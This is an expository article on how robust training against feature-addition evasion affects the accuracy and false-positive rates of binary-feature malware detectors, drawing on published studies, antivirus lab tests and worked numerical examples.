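# What robust training costs binary-feature malware detectors in accuracy and false positives

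## How resistance to added features can cost accuracy

A malware detector sorts programs into malicious and benign. The oldest detectors compare each file with a list of known threats. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which engineers use files that analysts have already labelled to fit a classifier, a mathematical function that turns a file's characteristics into a score. A classifier can catch malware that nobody has catalogued yet, but an attacker can often get a malicious program past it by adding harmless content, which lowers the score.

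Developers can train or constrain a detector to withstand padding. Such robust training often reduces clean performance, meaning performance on files that no attacker has altered to evade the detector. The hardened detector misses more malware, raises more false alarms on harmless programs, or both. Part of this loss follows from logic alone, as a toy example with three features can show, and part is an artefact of how studies report their results.

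### Programs as rows of 0s and 1s

Many detectors work from static features, properties that software can read off a file without running it. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) represents each Android app as a vector of 545,333 binary features. Each entry is 1 if the app has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Features include requesting access to the camera, calling the function that returns the phone's identity number, and containing a particular web address. Almost all entries are 0, since an average app in the paper's collection had only 48 of the features. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses similar vectors for Windows programs, with 22,761 features that each record whether the program uses a certain system function.

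A classifier with this kind of input is a binary-feature detector. It has no other information about the program, so two programs with the same vector get the same score, no matter how different their code is.

In the simplest binary-feature detector, each feature has a weight, and a program's score is the sum of the weights of the features present. Training gives negative weights to features that are common in benign programs. An attacker can therefore outweigh the malicious features by adding enough benign ones, without removing any of the malicious ones. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that the first layer of an ordinary neural network computes the same kind of sum and has the same problem.

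A feature-addition attack turns 0s into 1s in a malware sample's vector and never the reverse. An attacker can easily add a feature by importing a function that the program never calls, or by adding a line to the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its components and permissions. Removing a feature is harder because the malware may need it to do damage. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) give a more practical reason in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically, but removing an imported function requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware from its developer may not have. Herzog and colleagues call removal feasible but leave it outside the scope of their study, a common simplification in this literature.

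There is no obvious limit to how many features an attacker can add to malware. Changes made to a photograph to fool an image classifier must be invisible, but as Gimenez and colleagues observe, the victim of malware never looks at the file's contents. Grosse and colleagues got roughly 60% to 80% of detected malware past most of their networks even when they added at most 20 manifest entries per app. Microsoft reports on its security blog that attackers routinely add clean features to malware.

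### Training against additions

Adversarial training confronts the model with the attack while it is still learning. For each malware sample, the training program searches for the additions that mislead the current model most, then trains on the altered vector under its true label, "malware". As the model changes, so do the additions that mislead it, and the search starts again. Al-Dujaili and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, which apart from a constant factor is:

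min over θ of [ Σ (malware x) max { L(θ, x′, 1) : x′ in S(x) } + Σ (benign x) L(θ, x, 0) ]

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label (1 for malware, 0 for benign). S(x) contains x and every vector that an attacker can make from it by adding features, which means changing 0s to 1s. The inner maximum represents the attacker's choice of vector, and the outer minimum represents the defender's choice of θ.

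Benign files enter the second sum unaltered because, as Grosse and colleagues had argued, an honest developer has no reason to make an app look malicious. Al-Dujaili and colleagues replace each malware sample with its altered version, whereas Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, train on both versions.

### Measures of error

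The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that a detector flags as malware. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of malware that it flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malware that it misses, so a detector with a detection rate of 94% has an FNR of 6%.

Two other measures, accuracy and F1, combine these errors. Accuracy is the share of all files, malicious and benign, that the detector classifies correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, which is the share of flagged files that are malware. Both measures depend on the make-up of the test set as well as on the detector. The Android collection that Grosse and colleagues used held 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been 95.7% accurate on it.

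A classifier gives each file a score, and the detector flags files that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate (FPR) and the detection rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve, called the operating point. Operators usually start from a false-positive budget, the highest FPR they will accept, which is typically 1% or less for antivirus products. They therefore care most about detection at a fixed FPR, which is the detection rate when the threshold is set to keep the FPR within that budget.

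### Why a guarantee against additions has a price

If a detector flags a malware vector x and must keep flagging the sample whatever features an attacker adds, it has to flag every vector in S(x), because the attacker could produce any of them. If a benign program has all the features of x plus some of its own, it has the same vector as a padded version of x, so a detector that sees only the vector must flag both. The FPR is therefore at least the share of benign programs whose vectors contain the vector of some detected malware sample.

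Changing the model does not avoid this bound, and neither does more data or longer training if the features stay the same. The detector can lower the bound only by leaving some malware undetected even when nobody has altered it.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 malware files have only feature A, and the other 60 have A and B. Of 1,000 benign files, 979 have only feature C, 20 have A and C, and one has all three. A normally trained detector could learn to flag files that have A but not C, which separates the two groups perfectly. An attacker could then evade it every time by adding C to the malware.

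A robust detector cannot use the absence of C as evidence. To protect against malware that has only A, it must flag every file that contains A, including 21 benign files. If it protects only against malware that has both A and B, it flags just one benign file.

| Rule | FPR | Detection, unaltered malware | Detection after the attacker adds C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and not C | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A | 2.1% | 100% | 100% |
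| A and B | 0.1% | 60% | 60% |

Which robust rule is better depends on the highest FPR the operator can tolerate. If the limit is 3%, the operator can use the rule "A" without losing any detection. If the limit is 1%, "A" produces too many false positives, and the best remaining robust rule, "A and B", detects 40 percentage points less malware than the fragile rule. This difference is hard to see from accuracy alone, because "A" makes 21 errors on 1,100 files, which gives it an accuracy of 98.1%, less than two points below the fragile rule's perfect score.

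The argument also applies outside malware detection. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) links two examples of opposite classes whenever the sets of inputs an adversary can reach from them overlap. Each link limits how well a classifier can do on the two examples together. The links and the frequency of each example are enough to compute a minimum loss for any classifier. In the toy data, each malware vector is linked to the benign vectors that contain all its features.

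Herzog and colleagues measured something close to the rate of such collisions among Android apps from Google Play. Their description is brief, but they appear to have counted the malware samples whose features all occur together in some benign app. The share was 32% when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, 14% with a list of 100,000, and 3% when it used every feature string in the app. The decline makes sense because a short list leaves out most of what distinguishes one app from another. The 10,000-feature list kept a median of 28% of an app's strings. If this reading is right, a fully robust detector with the short list and no false alarms would have to miss about a third of the malware. The share does not translate directly into an FPR, because a few feature-rich benign apps might contain most of those malware vectors, and an operator who tolerates a small FPR could then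 accept the false alarms. In the toy data, every malware vector sits inside a benign one, yet a detector allowed an FPR of 0.1% still catches 60% of the malware.

A monotone detector, whose score never falls when a feature is added, fully resists added features at every threshold. This can reduce accuracy because the detector must ignore all evidence that a program is benign, including evidence that no attacker planted. Gimenez and colleagues prove that, conversely, any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone detector applied to suitably transformed features.

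Adversarial training imposes the requirement only in part. One reason is that it often covers a limited number of changes. If the 20 benign files in the example had 30 further features besides A, instead of just C, a detector trained against at most 20 additions could classify them as benign and still catch every attack within that limit. An attacker who added all 30 features would evade it. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes the same trade-off for documents, where a guarantee over larger changes covers more evasive variants but can also make malicious vectors more similar to benign ones and so affect the FPR.

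Even without a stated limit, training covers only a tiny fraction of S(x). A Windows program with 100 of the 22,761 features in the study by Al-Dujaili and colleagues has 2 to the power of 22,661 vectors in its set. Their search took 50 steps per sample and returned one altered vector. Over the whole of training, their most thorough variant used about four times as many distinct malware vectors as normal training did. The resulting network missed at most 7% of malware altered by any of the four search methods in their own framework, but 35% of malware altered by another group's attack. The formula also penalises errors on altered malware without forbidding them, so a model can still use some features that suggest a program is benign, even though this lets certain attacks succeed. A small measured loss of accuracy after adversarial training is therefore compatible with the set-inclusion argument,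 because the bound applies in full only to a detector that resists every addition.

### A shifted operating point or worse ranking

When a study reports that robust training changed a detector's error rates, the model may be giving higher scores to malware and benign files alike, and so flagging more of both. A new threshold can undo this shift of the operating point. Alternatively, the model may be ranking files less well, with benign programs scoring above malware more often, which a new threshold can't fix.

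Grosse and colleagues trained the same network several times without robust training, changing only the proportion of malware in each training batch, which seems to have shifted its operating point. With 10% malware, the network missed 17.2% of malicious apps and flagged 0.32% of benign ones. With 50%, it missed 6.4% and flagged 3.96%. If these two versions had been labeled "standard" and "robust", a reader could have reported that robust training raised the false positive rate by 3.6 points or that it raised detection by nearly 11 points, but could not tell from either number which version separates malware from benign apps better. The runs with 20% and 30% malware allow a fairer comparison because both flagged 1.29% of benign apps; they missed 8.7% and 9.7% of malware respectively.

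Adversarial training can push a model in the same direction. It trains the model on vectors that are full of features typical of benign software but labeled as malware, so the model becomes more likely to call such vectors malicious. Al-Dujaili and colleagues give a similar explanation for a pattern in their hardened networks, which tended to flag more benign programs and miss less malware. They report one pair of error rates per network and no detection rate at a fixed FPR, so it is unclear how much of the change a new threshold would reverse.

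In the toy example, resistance to added features makes the detector worse at ranking malicious files above benign ones. Suppose a file scores 2 if it has both A and B, 1 if it has A alone or with C, and 0 otherwise. This score is monotone, and its two useful thresholds give the two robust rules in the table. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 raises detection by 40 percentage points and FPR by 2. No threshold matches the fragile rule's full detection with no false alarms, because 20 benign files now have the same score as 40 malicious ones.

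A popular measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random malware file outscores a random benign one, with ties counting half. AUC doesn't depend on the decision threshold, so a drop in AUC means the ranking itself got worse. When Gimenez and colleagues forced a tree-based model to be monotone on a widely used set of numerical features of Windows files, its AUC fell from 97.5% to 92.7%. But AUC averages over all false positive rates, most of which no antivirus vendor would consider. In the toy example, AUC drops from 100% to 99.5%, while detection at a false positive rate of at most 1% drops by 40 points.

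Only a comparison of detection rates at the same, realistic FPR isolates the loss that matters to an operator. Berlin (2026) explains in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* that retraining shifts a model's scores, so each release needs a new threshold, which can be set with benign files alone. The new threshold restores the intended FPR even for a model that has become much worse at catching malware, so Berlin judges quality separately, by detection at a fixed FPR. *RS-Del* (2023), a study of detectors with guarantees against edits to a file, likewise compares its models at an FPR of 0.5%.

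Bošanský and colleagues, most of them at the antivirus company Avast, chose thresholds on one set of files and then checked the false positive rate (FPR) on later files, because a method that exceeds its target FPR can detect more malware simply by flagging more files. In one week, a hardened network with a target FPR of 10% flagged 22% of benign files. When the FPRs did match, the detection rates of normal and adversarial training differed by at most about 3 percentage points on Avast's own data. Their features were not purely binary and their attacks did more than add features, so their method of comparison is more likely to apply to binary-feature detectors than the 3-point figure is.

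Low FPR budgets also require large test sets. By Berlin's rule of thumb, measuring an FPR of p to within a relative error of r takes about 4/(r²p) benign files. For a relative error of 25%, that is 6,400 files at an FPR of 1% and 64,000 at 0.1%. The test set of Al-Dujaili and colleagues held 3,800 benign programs, so a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% would have depended on about four of them.

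## How many false alarms an antivirus product can afford

Antivirus products scan far more harmless files than malicious ones, so even a low false positive rate can produce more alarms than people can check. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, cite a ratio of about 80 benign files to every malicious one on a network. They write that operators of production systems want a false positive rate of at most 0.1% (one benign file flagged in 1,000), and preferably 0.001% or less (one in 100,000).

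There is no standard limit on an antivirus product's false-positive rate. The studies that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed set limits from 0.00002% to 0.1%. The organisers of an Android malware competition set a limit of 1%, ten times the highest rate that Nguyen's operators would accept.

More recent statements tend to describe the harm without naming a rate. AV-Comparatives, which tests antivirus products, says in its *Details of False Alarms* (2026) that a product should not flag any clean file, however few people use that file. A single customer report of a false alarm can create a lot of engineering and support work, and the alarm itself sometimes leads to lost data or an unusable system. Its *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026) describes false alarms as particularly disruptive for businesses.

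### What one percentage point adds

Suppose a company's computers receive 1,000,000 benign files and 12,500 malicious ones, a ratio of 80 to 1. A detector with a 90% detection rate catches 11,250 of the malicious files. Its precision then depends on the FPR, which determines how many false alarms it raises.

| FPR | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 36% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 53% |
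| 0.1% | 1,000 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99.9% |

The last column follows from a short formula, in which 80 is the number of benign files per malicious one:

precision = TPR / (TPR + 80 × FPR)

An extra percentage point of FPR adds 10,000 false alarms, but it lowers precision much more when the detector's initial FPR is low. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the number of false alarms, while a rise from 0.1% to 1.1% multiplies it by eleven and cuts precision from 92% to 51%.

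If the detection rate falls from 90% to 89%, the company misses 125 more malicious files, whereas a one-point rise in FPR on this network causes 10,000 more false alarms. One missed infection can do more damage than many false alarms, so we can't tell from these counts alone which loss is worse. Accuracy is still a poor guide, because on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, either change lowers it by half a point.

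Precision on a balanced test set is misleadingly high for the same reason. With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, 90% detection at an FPR of 1% gives a precision of 98.9%. On a well-kept computer where one malicious file arrives for every 10,000 benign ones, the same detection rate with an FPR of only 0.01% would still produce more false alarms than real detections. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 industry survey in which incident response teams often faced false positive rates above 50%. That is presumably the share of alerts that were false, since no usable product flags half of all benign files. It would put those teams near the top of the table.

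If robust training raises a detector's false positive rate by a percentage point, its operator will therefore seldom accept the extra false alarms. Operators usually raise the detection threshold instead, which makes the detector miss more malware.

### How testing laboratories score false alarms

AV-TEST, a German laboratory, tests for false alarms in three stages, according to its *Test Modules under Windows*. Testers visit several hundred popular websites, scan a large archive of harmless files, and install and use current versions of widely used programs. They leave out grey-area software, such as password-recovery tools, so that any alarm is clearly a mistake.

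In March and April 2026 the laboratory tested 14 consumer products by copying more than 1.5 million harmless files to each computer. Selinger (2026) reports in *The best security solutions for Windows 11* that 13 of the products flagged at most one or two files and got the full 6 points for usability. EnigmaSoft's product raised 15 alarms, blocked two programs and got 3.5 points. Fifteen alarms in 1.5 million files is an FPR of 0.001%, the level that Nguyen's operators would prefer. A product needs 17.5 of 18 points over three categories to earn the laboratory's top label, so it can lose at most half a point in total.

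Business products did even better. *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (Selinger, 2026) describes a test with nearly 1.5 million harmless files in which several products flagged one file and the rest flagged none. All 16 received full marks. A product with an FPR of 1% would have raised about 15,000 false alarms in either test.

AV-Comparatives publishes counts instead of rates. In March 2026, according to its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), 20 consumer products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms, 14 on average, on a set of clean files whose size the organisation does not state. Testers also ran 10,000 malware samples and grouped the products by how many they stopped. A product in the best group could still lose its award to false alarms:

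| False alarms | Award for a product in the best protection group |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Advanced+ |
| 11 to 20 | Advanced |
| 21 to 40 | Standard |
| More than 40 | Tested |

F-Secure and TotalAV each stopped 9,998 of the 10,000 samples, more than any other product, but were rated only "Advanced" because each raised 19 false alarms. Fortect, which uses the same detection engine, let five samples through but got the higher "Advanced+" rating because it raised only 10 false alarms.

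AV-Comparatives weighs false alarms together with detection rates because a product prone to false alarms can reach a high detection rate more easily. Another testing company, SE Labs, also gives separate ratings for protection and the handling of legitimate software in its *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026).

### Rare files and common files

All these tests count files or programs, not the computers that a false alarm affects. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that identified svchost.exe, a core part of Windows, as a virus on machines running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. In a test with a million benign files, that mistake would have counted as one false alarm, but affected computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

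More recently, TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reported that Microsoft's security software had wrongly flagged links to Google Search. The error involved links, so a file classifier would not have caused it, but it is another mistake about one very common item.

A per-file FPR counts each distinct benign file once, while a prevalence-weighted FPR counts it once for every computer that has it. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 benign files, ten files are on a million computers each, and the other 9,990 are on 100 computers each. A detector that flags 100 of the rare files has a per-file FPR of 1%, but only 0.09% of the installed copies set off an alarm. If it flags a single common file instead, the per-file FPR is 0.01%, but 9% of the installed copies set off an alarm, on a million computers.

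AV-Comparatives argues that false alarms on rare files matter because the rule that wrongly flags an obscure program may flag a popular one next time. It estimates the prevalence of each wrongly flagged file on a five-level scale, from fewer than a hundred users to hundreds of thousands or millions, but doesn't base its ratings on prevalence alone. Errors on the most widely used files also seldom appear in a test on any given day, because vendors usually notice and fix them very quickly.

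In research on robust training, a per-file FPR measures how often a detector flags benign files, but not how many users each false alarm affects. Two detectors with the same FPR could cause very different amounts of trouble if one flags hobbyists' tools and the other flags office software. Public malware datasets rarely include the installation counts needed to measure this difference.

### Allowlists and reputation data

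Antivirus products seldom treat a classifier's verdict as final. Vendors keep allowlists of trusted files and software publishers. The product can compute a file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and suppress the alarm if the hash is on the list. It can also suppress alarms for files that no analyst has examined by using reputation data, such as how many computers have the file and how long it has been in circulation.

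AV-Comparatives warns that false positive rates can be higher when a computer is offline, because the product can't consult the vendor's online allowlist. It also says that products with the same detection engine can differ in false alarms, for reasons that include allowlists, internal settings, additional engines and quality control. Any of these may explain why Fortect had 10 false alarms and F-Secure had 19.

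Allowlists are especially useful alongside a robust detector, which can't treat benign features as evidence that a file is harmless. An attacker can copy those features into malware but can't give it the hash of a trusted file, because adding even one import changes a file's contents and therefore its hash. The product can therefore use an allowlist to clear trusted files without letting attackers evade detection by adding features.

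If the classifier has an FPR of 1% and the product's overall FPR should be no more than 0.001%, the product's other layers have to suppress 99.9% of the classifier's false alarms. If robust training raises the classifier's FPR to 2%, the same layers let through twice as many false alarms, and they would have to suppress 99.95% to get back to the old level. The remaining false alarms will tend to fall on new releases, niche tools and companies' in-house programs, for which the vendor has no allowlist entry and little reputation data. Some vendors dispute false alarms by arguing that a file was too new and still awaiting approval, but AV-Comparatives rejects this excuse.

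AV-TEST's results therefore can't serve directly as a false-positive limit for a classifier. They describe whole products, and the laboratory takes its test files from a 15-year-old archive of known benign software, much of which vendors probably also know. If a product raises one false alarm in 1.5 million files, the classifier inside it may raise thousands on its own.

### Setting the threshold

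To reach an FPR of 0.1%, a developer picks a threshold that 0.1% of a set of benign files score above. Many researchers have used the test set for this, which guarantees that the measured FPR matches the target. A developer cannot do this in practice, because the test set stands for files that the detector has not yet scanned. Nguyen and colleagues write that every earlier malware study they knew of either made this mistake or did not explain how the threshold was chosen.

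The researchers recommend setting the threshold on a separate validation set and applying it unchanged to the test set. The developer can then compare the target FPR with the one the detector actually produces. When the researchers compared the two procedures, the detection rate at a given FPR differed by more than 30% in relative terms for some models and datasets, and the gap generally grew as the FPR shrank.

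A threshold chosen on validation data can miss its target FPR by chance. With 10,000 benign validation files and a target of 0.1%, the ten highest-scoring files determine the threshold. Another sample of the same size might easily have six or fourteen files above it. New kinds of software and malware add further error, so a product that met its target at release can miss it months later. Nguyen and colleagues allowed for some of this error by aiming for 0.9 times the FPR they wanted.

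To judge detection and budget together, they subtract a penalty from the detection rate whenever a model exceeds its target:

C = TPR − max(actual FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR

In their example, a detector catches 90% of malware with an actual FPR of 0.11%. If the target FPR is 0.1%, the detector exceeds it by a tenth of the target, and C is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the target is 0.01%, the detector exceeds it by ten times the target, and C is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1.

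The penalty per excess false alarm grows as the budget shrinks. Exceeding the budget by a tenth always lowers the score as much as losing ten percentage points of detection, which means missing 1,250 malicious files on the network with 12,500. A tenth of the budget there is 1,000 false alarms if the budget is 1%, and 10 if it is 0.01%. Each excess false alarm therefore lowers the score about as much as 1.25 missed malicious files at the 1% budget and 125 at the 0.01% budget. That suits an operator for whom the budget is a hard limit, but it would make little sense for one trying to minimise total damage.

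### Detection under a tight budget

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on two public collections of Windows files. EMBER2018 has 200,000 test files, half of them benign. SOREL-20M, from the security company Sophos, has about 4.2 million, 2.8 million of them benign. All the models had normal training, and each result comes from an average over several versions of the model. The table gives the detection rate at each target, with the actual FPR in brackets.

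| Data and model | Target 1% | Target 0.1% | Target 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M, neural networks | 97.8% (0.87%) | 94.4% (0.097%) | 90.2% (0.0089%) |
| SOREL-20M, decision trees | 80.6% (1.18%) | 52.6% (0.149%) | 23.0% (0.0043%) |
| EMBER2018, decision trees | 88.1% (1.81%) | 69.5% (0.155%) | 48.9% (0.008%) |
| EMBER2018, neural network on raw bytes | 76.0% (1.18%) | 50.0% (0.081%) | 24.2% (0.008%) |
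| EMBER2018, logistic regression | 77.8% (0.96%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The logistic regression in the last row is a binary-feature detector whose input records whether each of 94,225 byte sequences occurs in the file. It had the highest accuracy of any model that the researchers ran on EMBER2018, 94.7%, and an AUC of 98.2%. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected no malware, probably because so many benign files shared the highest scores with malware that the only threshold that met the target flagged no files. The researchers compare using such a detector to having no antivirus installed.

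The decision trees on EMBER2018 have the opposite weakness. At the 1% target they caught 88% of malware, but their false positive rate exceeded the target by 80%, which reduced their penalised score to 0.08. The logistic regression stayed within the target and scored 0.78. At the 0.1% target, the trees scored higher than the logistic regression, even though they were penalised for overshooting again.

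These figures also show how much detection a model may lose if robust training raises its FPR. Suppose that robust training made the FPR of the SOREL-20M models ten times as high at every threshold but did not change detection. An operator with a 1% FPR limit would have to move to the threshold that used to give 0.1%. The neural networks would lose about 3 percentage points of detection, and the decision trees 28. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but for the trees it could easily determine whether anyone deploys the robustly trained version.

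A small gain in accuracy can also accompany a large gain in detection at a low FPR. Averaging five neural networks that differed only in their random starting values raised accuracy on SOREL-20M from 98.6% to 98.8%. Nguyen and colleagues report 80% detection at an FPR of 0.001% for the best type of model, compared with the 69% they would have expected from earlier methods.

The researchers improved the results further by adjusting each file's score for uncertainty, which they estimated partly from how much the averaged models disagreed about the file. For the SOREL-20M decision trees at a target FPR of 0.1%, one version of the adjustment cut the actual FPR from 0.149% to 0.097% and raised detection from 52.6% to 53.4%. The penalised score rose from 0.03 to 0.53, mainly because the model no longer exceeded the target FPR.

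### How many benign files a claim needs

A detector can have a nonzero FPR and still produce no false alarms in a test. If its true FPR is p, the probability of no false alarms on n independent benign files is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit on the FPR at the usual 95% confidence level. If a test on 3,000 files produces no false alarms, the limit is about 0.1%. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 files without a false alarm, and 0.001% takes about 300,000.

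Those numbers are minimums, and they apply only if the detector makes no mistakes. To estimate a rate rather than just set an upper limit on it, a tester has to see a fair number of false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues consider a result unreliable if the size of the test set times the desired FPR is below 100. If only benign files are counted, the test set needs at least 100,000 files for an FPR of 0.1% and a million for 0.01%. This rule agrees with Berlin's formula for a relative error of 20%.

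Some of the paper's results fall short of this standard. EMBER2018 has 100,000 benign test files, so a target of 0.01% allows ten false alarms, and the 0.008% in the table is eight files. Even SOREL-20M is too small for the strictest target, 0.001%, which allowed the neural networks 28 false alarms. They produced 12. The 80% detection rate at that target was measured on more than a million malware samples, but the FPR beside it is only a rough estimate.

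The formulas also assume that the benign files are independent draws from the files the product will scan in use. Versions of the same program are not independent, because a detector that flags one will probably flag the others. AV-Comparatives deals with this by counting several alarms on one application as a single false alarm.

Most research on robust training uses much smaller collections. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested on 3,800 benign programs, so a rise of one percentage point in the false positive rate adds 38 false alarms and is easy to see. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% would add only about three and would hardly show.

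### Why Google rejected a two-point loss

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, shows how a company with a very large service weighed a small loss of accuracy. It examined Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify the type of an attached file so that Gmail can send it to a suitable malware scanner, such as one for PDF documents. An attacker who disguises a malicious PDF as another type can get it sent to the wrong scanner. Changing 13 bytes per file made Magika misidentify 90% of files in common formats while keeping the files valid.

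One defence was adversarial training. A search program changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes in each training file to mislead the public version of Magika, and a private version then learned from both the original and the altered file. Training with changes of up to 10 bytes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training with up to 15 lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded almost every time.

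Nasr and colleagues did not pursue the method. They argue that even a small drop in accuracy affects millions of users in a service this size. A drop of two percentage points means 20,000 more errors per million files. They also argue that a determined attacker could train a similar model and practise attacks on it. Gmail instead adopted a defence that scrambles the input bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. An attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed against this defence 20% of the time.

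The size of the accuracy loss is less certain than the reasoning. The researchers say they used the same 1,130 files in all their experiments, ten for each of 113 file types. If so, two percentage points are about 23 files. They also chose the version of each adversarially trained model that did best on the test set, which may make the loss look smaller than it would be on new files.

The percentages also do not carry over to binary-feature detectors. Magika reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and an attacker can replace those bytes with any others that keep the file valid, whereas feature addition only turns 0s into 1s. Magika's errors also differ from a malware detector's. A misidentified file goes to the wrong scanner, which may or may not lead to a false alarm or a missed infection, so a two-point loss of accuracy in Magika does not mean a two-point rise in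 the FPR of Gmail's malware detection.

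## Windows programs described by their imported functions

In 2018 Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained six versions of a Windows malware detector, one normally and five against different attacks that add features, and compared their errors on unaltered files. Accuracy hardly changed, but the version that best resisted attack raised 44% more false alarms than the normally trained one.

### The data and the attacks

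The researchers collected 34,995 malicious programs from VirusShare, a malware repository, and 19,696 benign ones from download sites. They checked the labels with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. A file counted as benign only if no engine flagged it, and as malicious only if more than half did. They then took 19,000 files of each kind and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so the test set had 3,800 benign and 3,800 malicious files.

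The detector is a neural network with three hidden layers of 300 units each. Its input is the vector of 22,761 imported functions, and its two outputs are "benign" and "malicious".

Each attack starts from the malware's own feature vector and uses the gradient to change it step by step. The gradient gives the rate at which the network's loss would change if a feature's value rose slightly.

- dFGSM nudges every feature value up or down in small steps between 0 and 1, whichever way increases the loss, and finally rounds each value with a fixed cutoff.
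- rFGSM does the same but draws a random cutoff for each feature, so a value of 0.7 becomes a 1 with a probability of 70%.
- BGA adds, at each step, every feature whose effect on the loss is at least as large as the root mean square over all features, and keeps the most damaging vector it has visited.
- BCA adds only the one feature with the largest effect on the loss at each step.
- The Grosse attack, which Grosse and colleagues developed for Android apps, picks features that raise the network's "benign" output, whatever happens to the other output.

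### Errors on unaltered files

The paper gives the hardened networks' results as differences from the normally trained network. In absolute terms they are:

| Training | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | FPR + FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 16.3% |
| dFGSM | 92.0% | 9.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| rFGSM | 91.3% | 11.8% | 5.7% | 17.5% |
| BGA | 92.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 15.8% |
| BCA | 91.6% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 16.7% |
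| Grosse | 90.8% | 4.3% | 14.0% | 18.3% |

Al-Dujaili and colleagues correctly describe the accuracy of all the hardened networks as comparable to that of the ordinary one. Training with rFGSM lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. But the rFGSM network wrongly flagged about 448 of the 3,800 benign files, compared with about 312 for the ordinary network, while missing about 91 fewer malicious files. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so the extra detections offset most of the roughly 137 extra false alarms, leaving about 46 more errors among 7,600 files.

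The Grosse network's FPR, by contrast, fell by almost half, to 4.3%, while the share of malware it missed rose from 8.1% to 14.0%. Its accuracy was only half a percentage point below the rFGSM network's, although it raised little more than a third as many false alarms.

The cancellation would not happen on a network where malware is rare. The company in the earlier example has a million benign files and 12,500 malicious ones. If no attacker had altered the malicious files, switching from ordinary to rFGSM training would catch 300 more of them but add 36,000 false alarms. Precision would fall from 12% to 9%.

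Chance is unlikely to explain the 3.6-point rise in FPR, because with 3,800 benign files, sampling error in a rate near 10% is typically about half a point. Two later papers also support the baseline. *An MDL-Based Classifier for Transactional Datasets with Application in Malware Detection* (2019) trained an ordinary network of the same size on the same collection, with different training settings, and measured an FPR of 8.04% and an FNR of 8.12% on 4,924 benign and 4,924 malicious test files. Asadi and Varadharajan (2019) measured 7.96% and 8.16% in *Towards a Robust Classifier*. Neither paper retrained the hardened networks, so the 11.8% still comes from a single network. The half-point differences elsewhere in the table are small enough to be noise.

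### How much a new threshold could undo

Because the test set is balanced, the sum of FPR and FNR is twice the overall error rate, so it provides no more information about a network than accuracy does. The sum rose from 16.3% to 17.5% with rFGSM training. This rise does not by itself show a small loss of quality, because changing the threshold of the same network can also change the sum.

Only the BGA network can be compared directly with the ordinary network, because both flagged 8.2% of benign files. The BGA network missed 7.6% of malware and the ordinary network missed 8.1%, a difference of about 19 files. At this one false-positive rate, BGA training did not measurably reduce malware detection.

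For the others, a rough calculation can estimate the effect of a new threshold. If the scores of benign and malicious files follow two bell curves of equal width, the ordinary network's whole ROC curve can be calculated from one pair of error rates. With its threshold lowered to give an FPR of 11.8%, the ordinary network would miss about 5.4% of malware, close to the rFGSM network's 5.7%. With the threshold raised to give an FPR of 4.3%, it would miss about 14.2%, close to the Grosse network's 14.0%. The remaining networks also come within about half a percentage point of this curve.

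On that assumption, nearly all the differences in the table are shifts of the operating point, and robust training hardly affected how well the networks ranked files. But the assumption may be wrong. Lowering a threshold never loses a detection, so the ordinary network would catch at least 91.9% of malware at an FPR of 11.8%, but the published figures don't show how much more. The rFGSM network's 94.3% would be a substantial loss if the ordinary network would catch 97% at that FPR, and an improvement in ranking if it would catch 93%. Finding out which is true would require ROC curves or detection rates at a common FPR.

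Some classifiers do rank these files better than others. *An MDL-Based Classifier* tests a classifier that compares a file with lists of functions that often appear together. It had an FPR of 4.18% and missed 25.22% of malware. The Grosse network missed 14.0% at nearly the same FPR, though on a slightly different test set. Changing the threshold would probably not close this 11-point gap.

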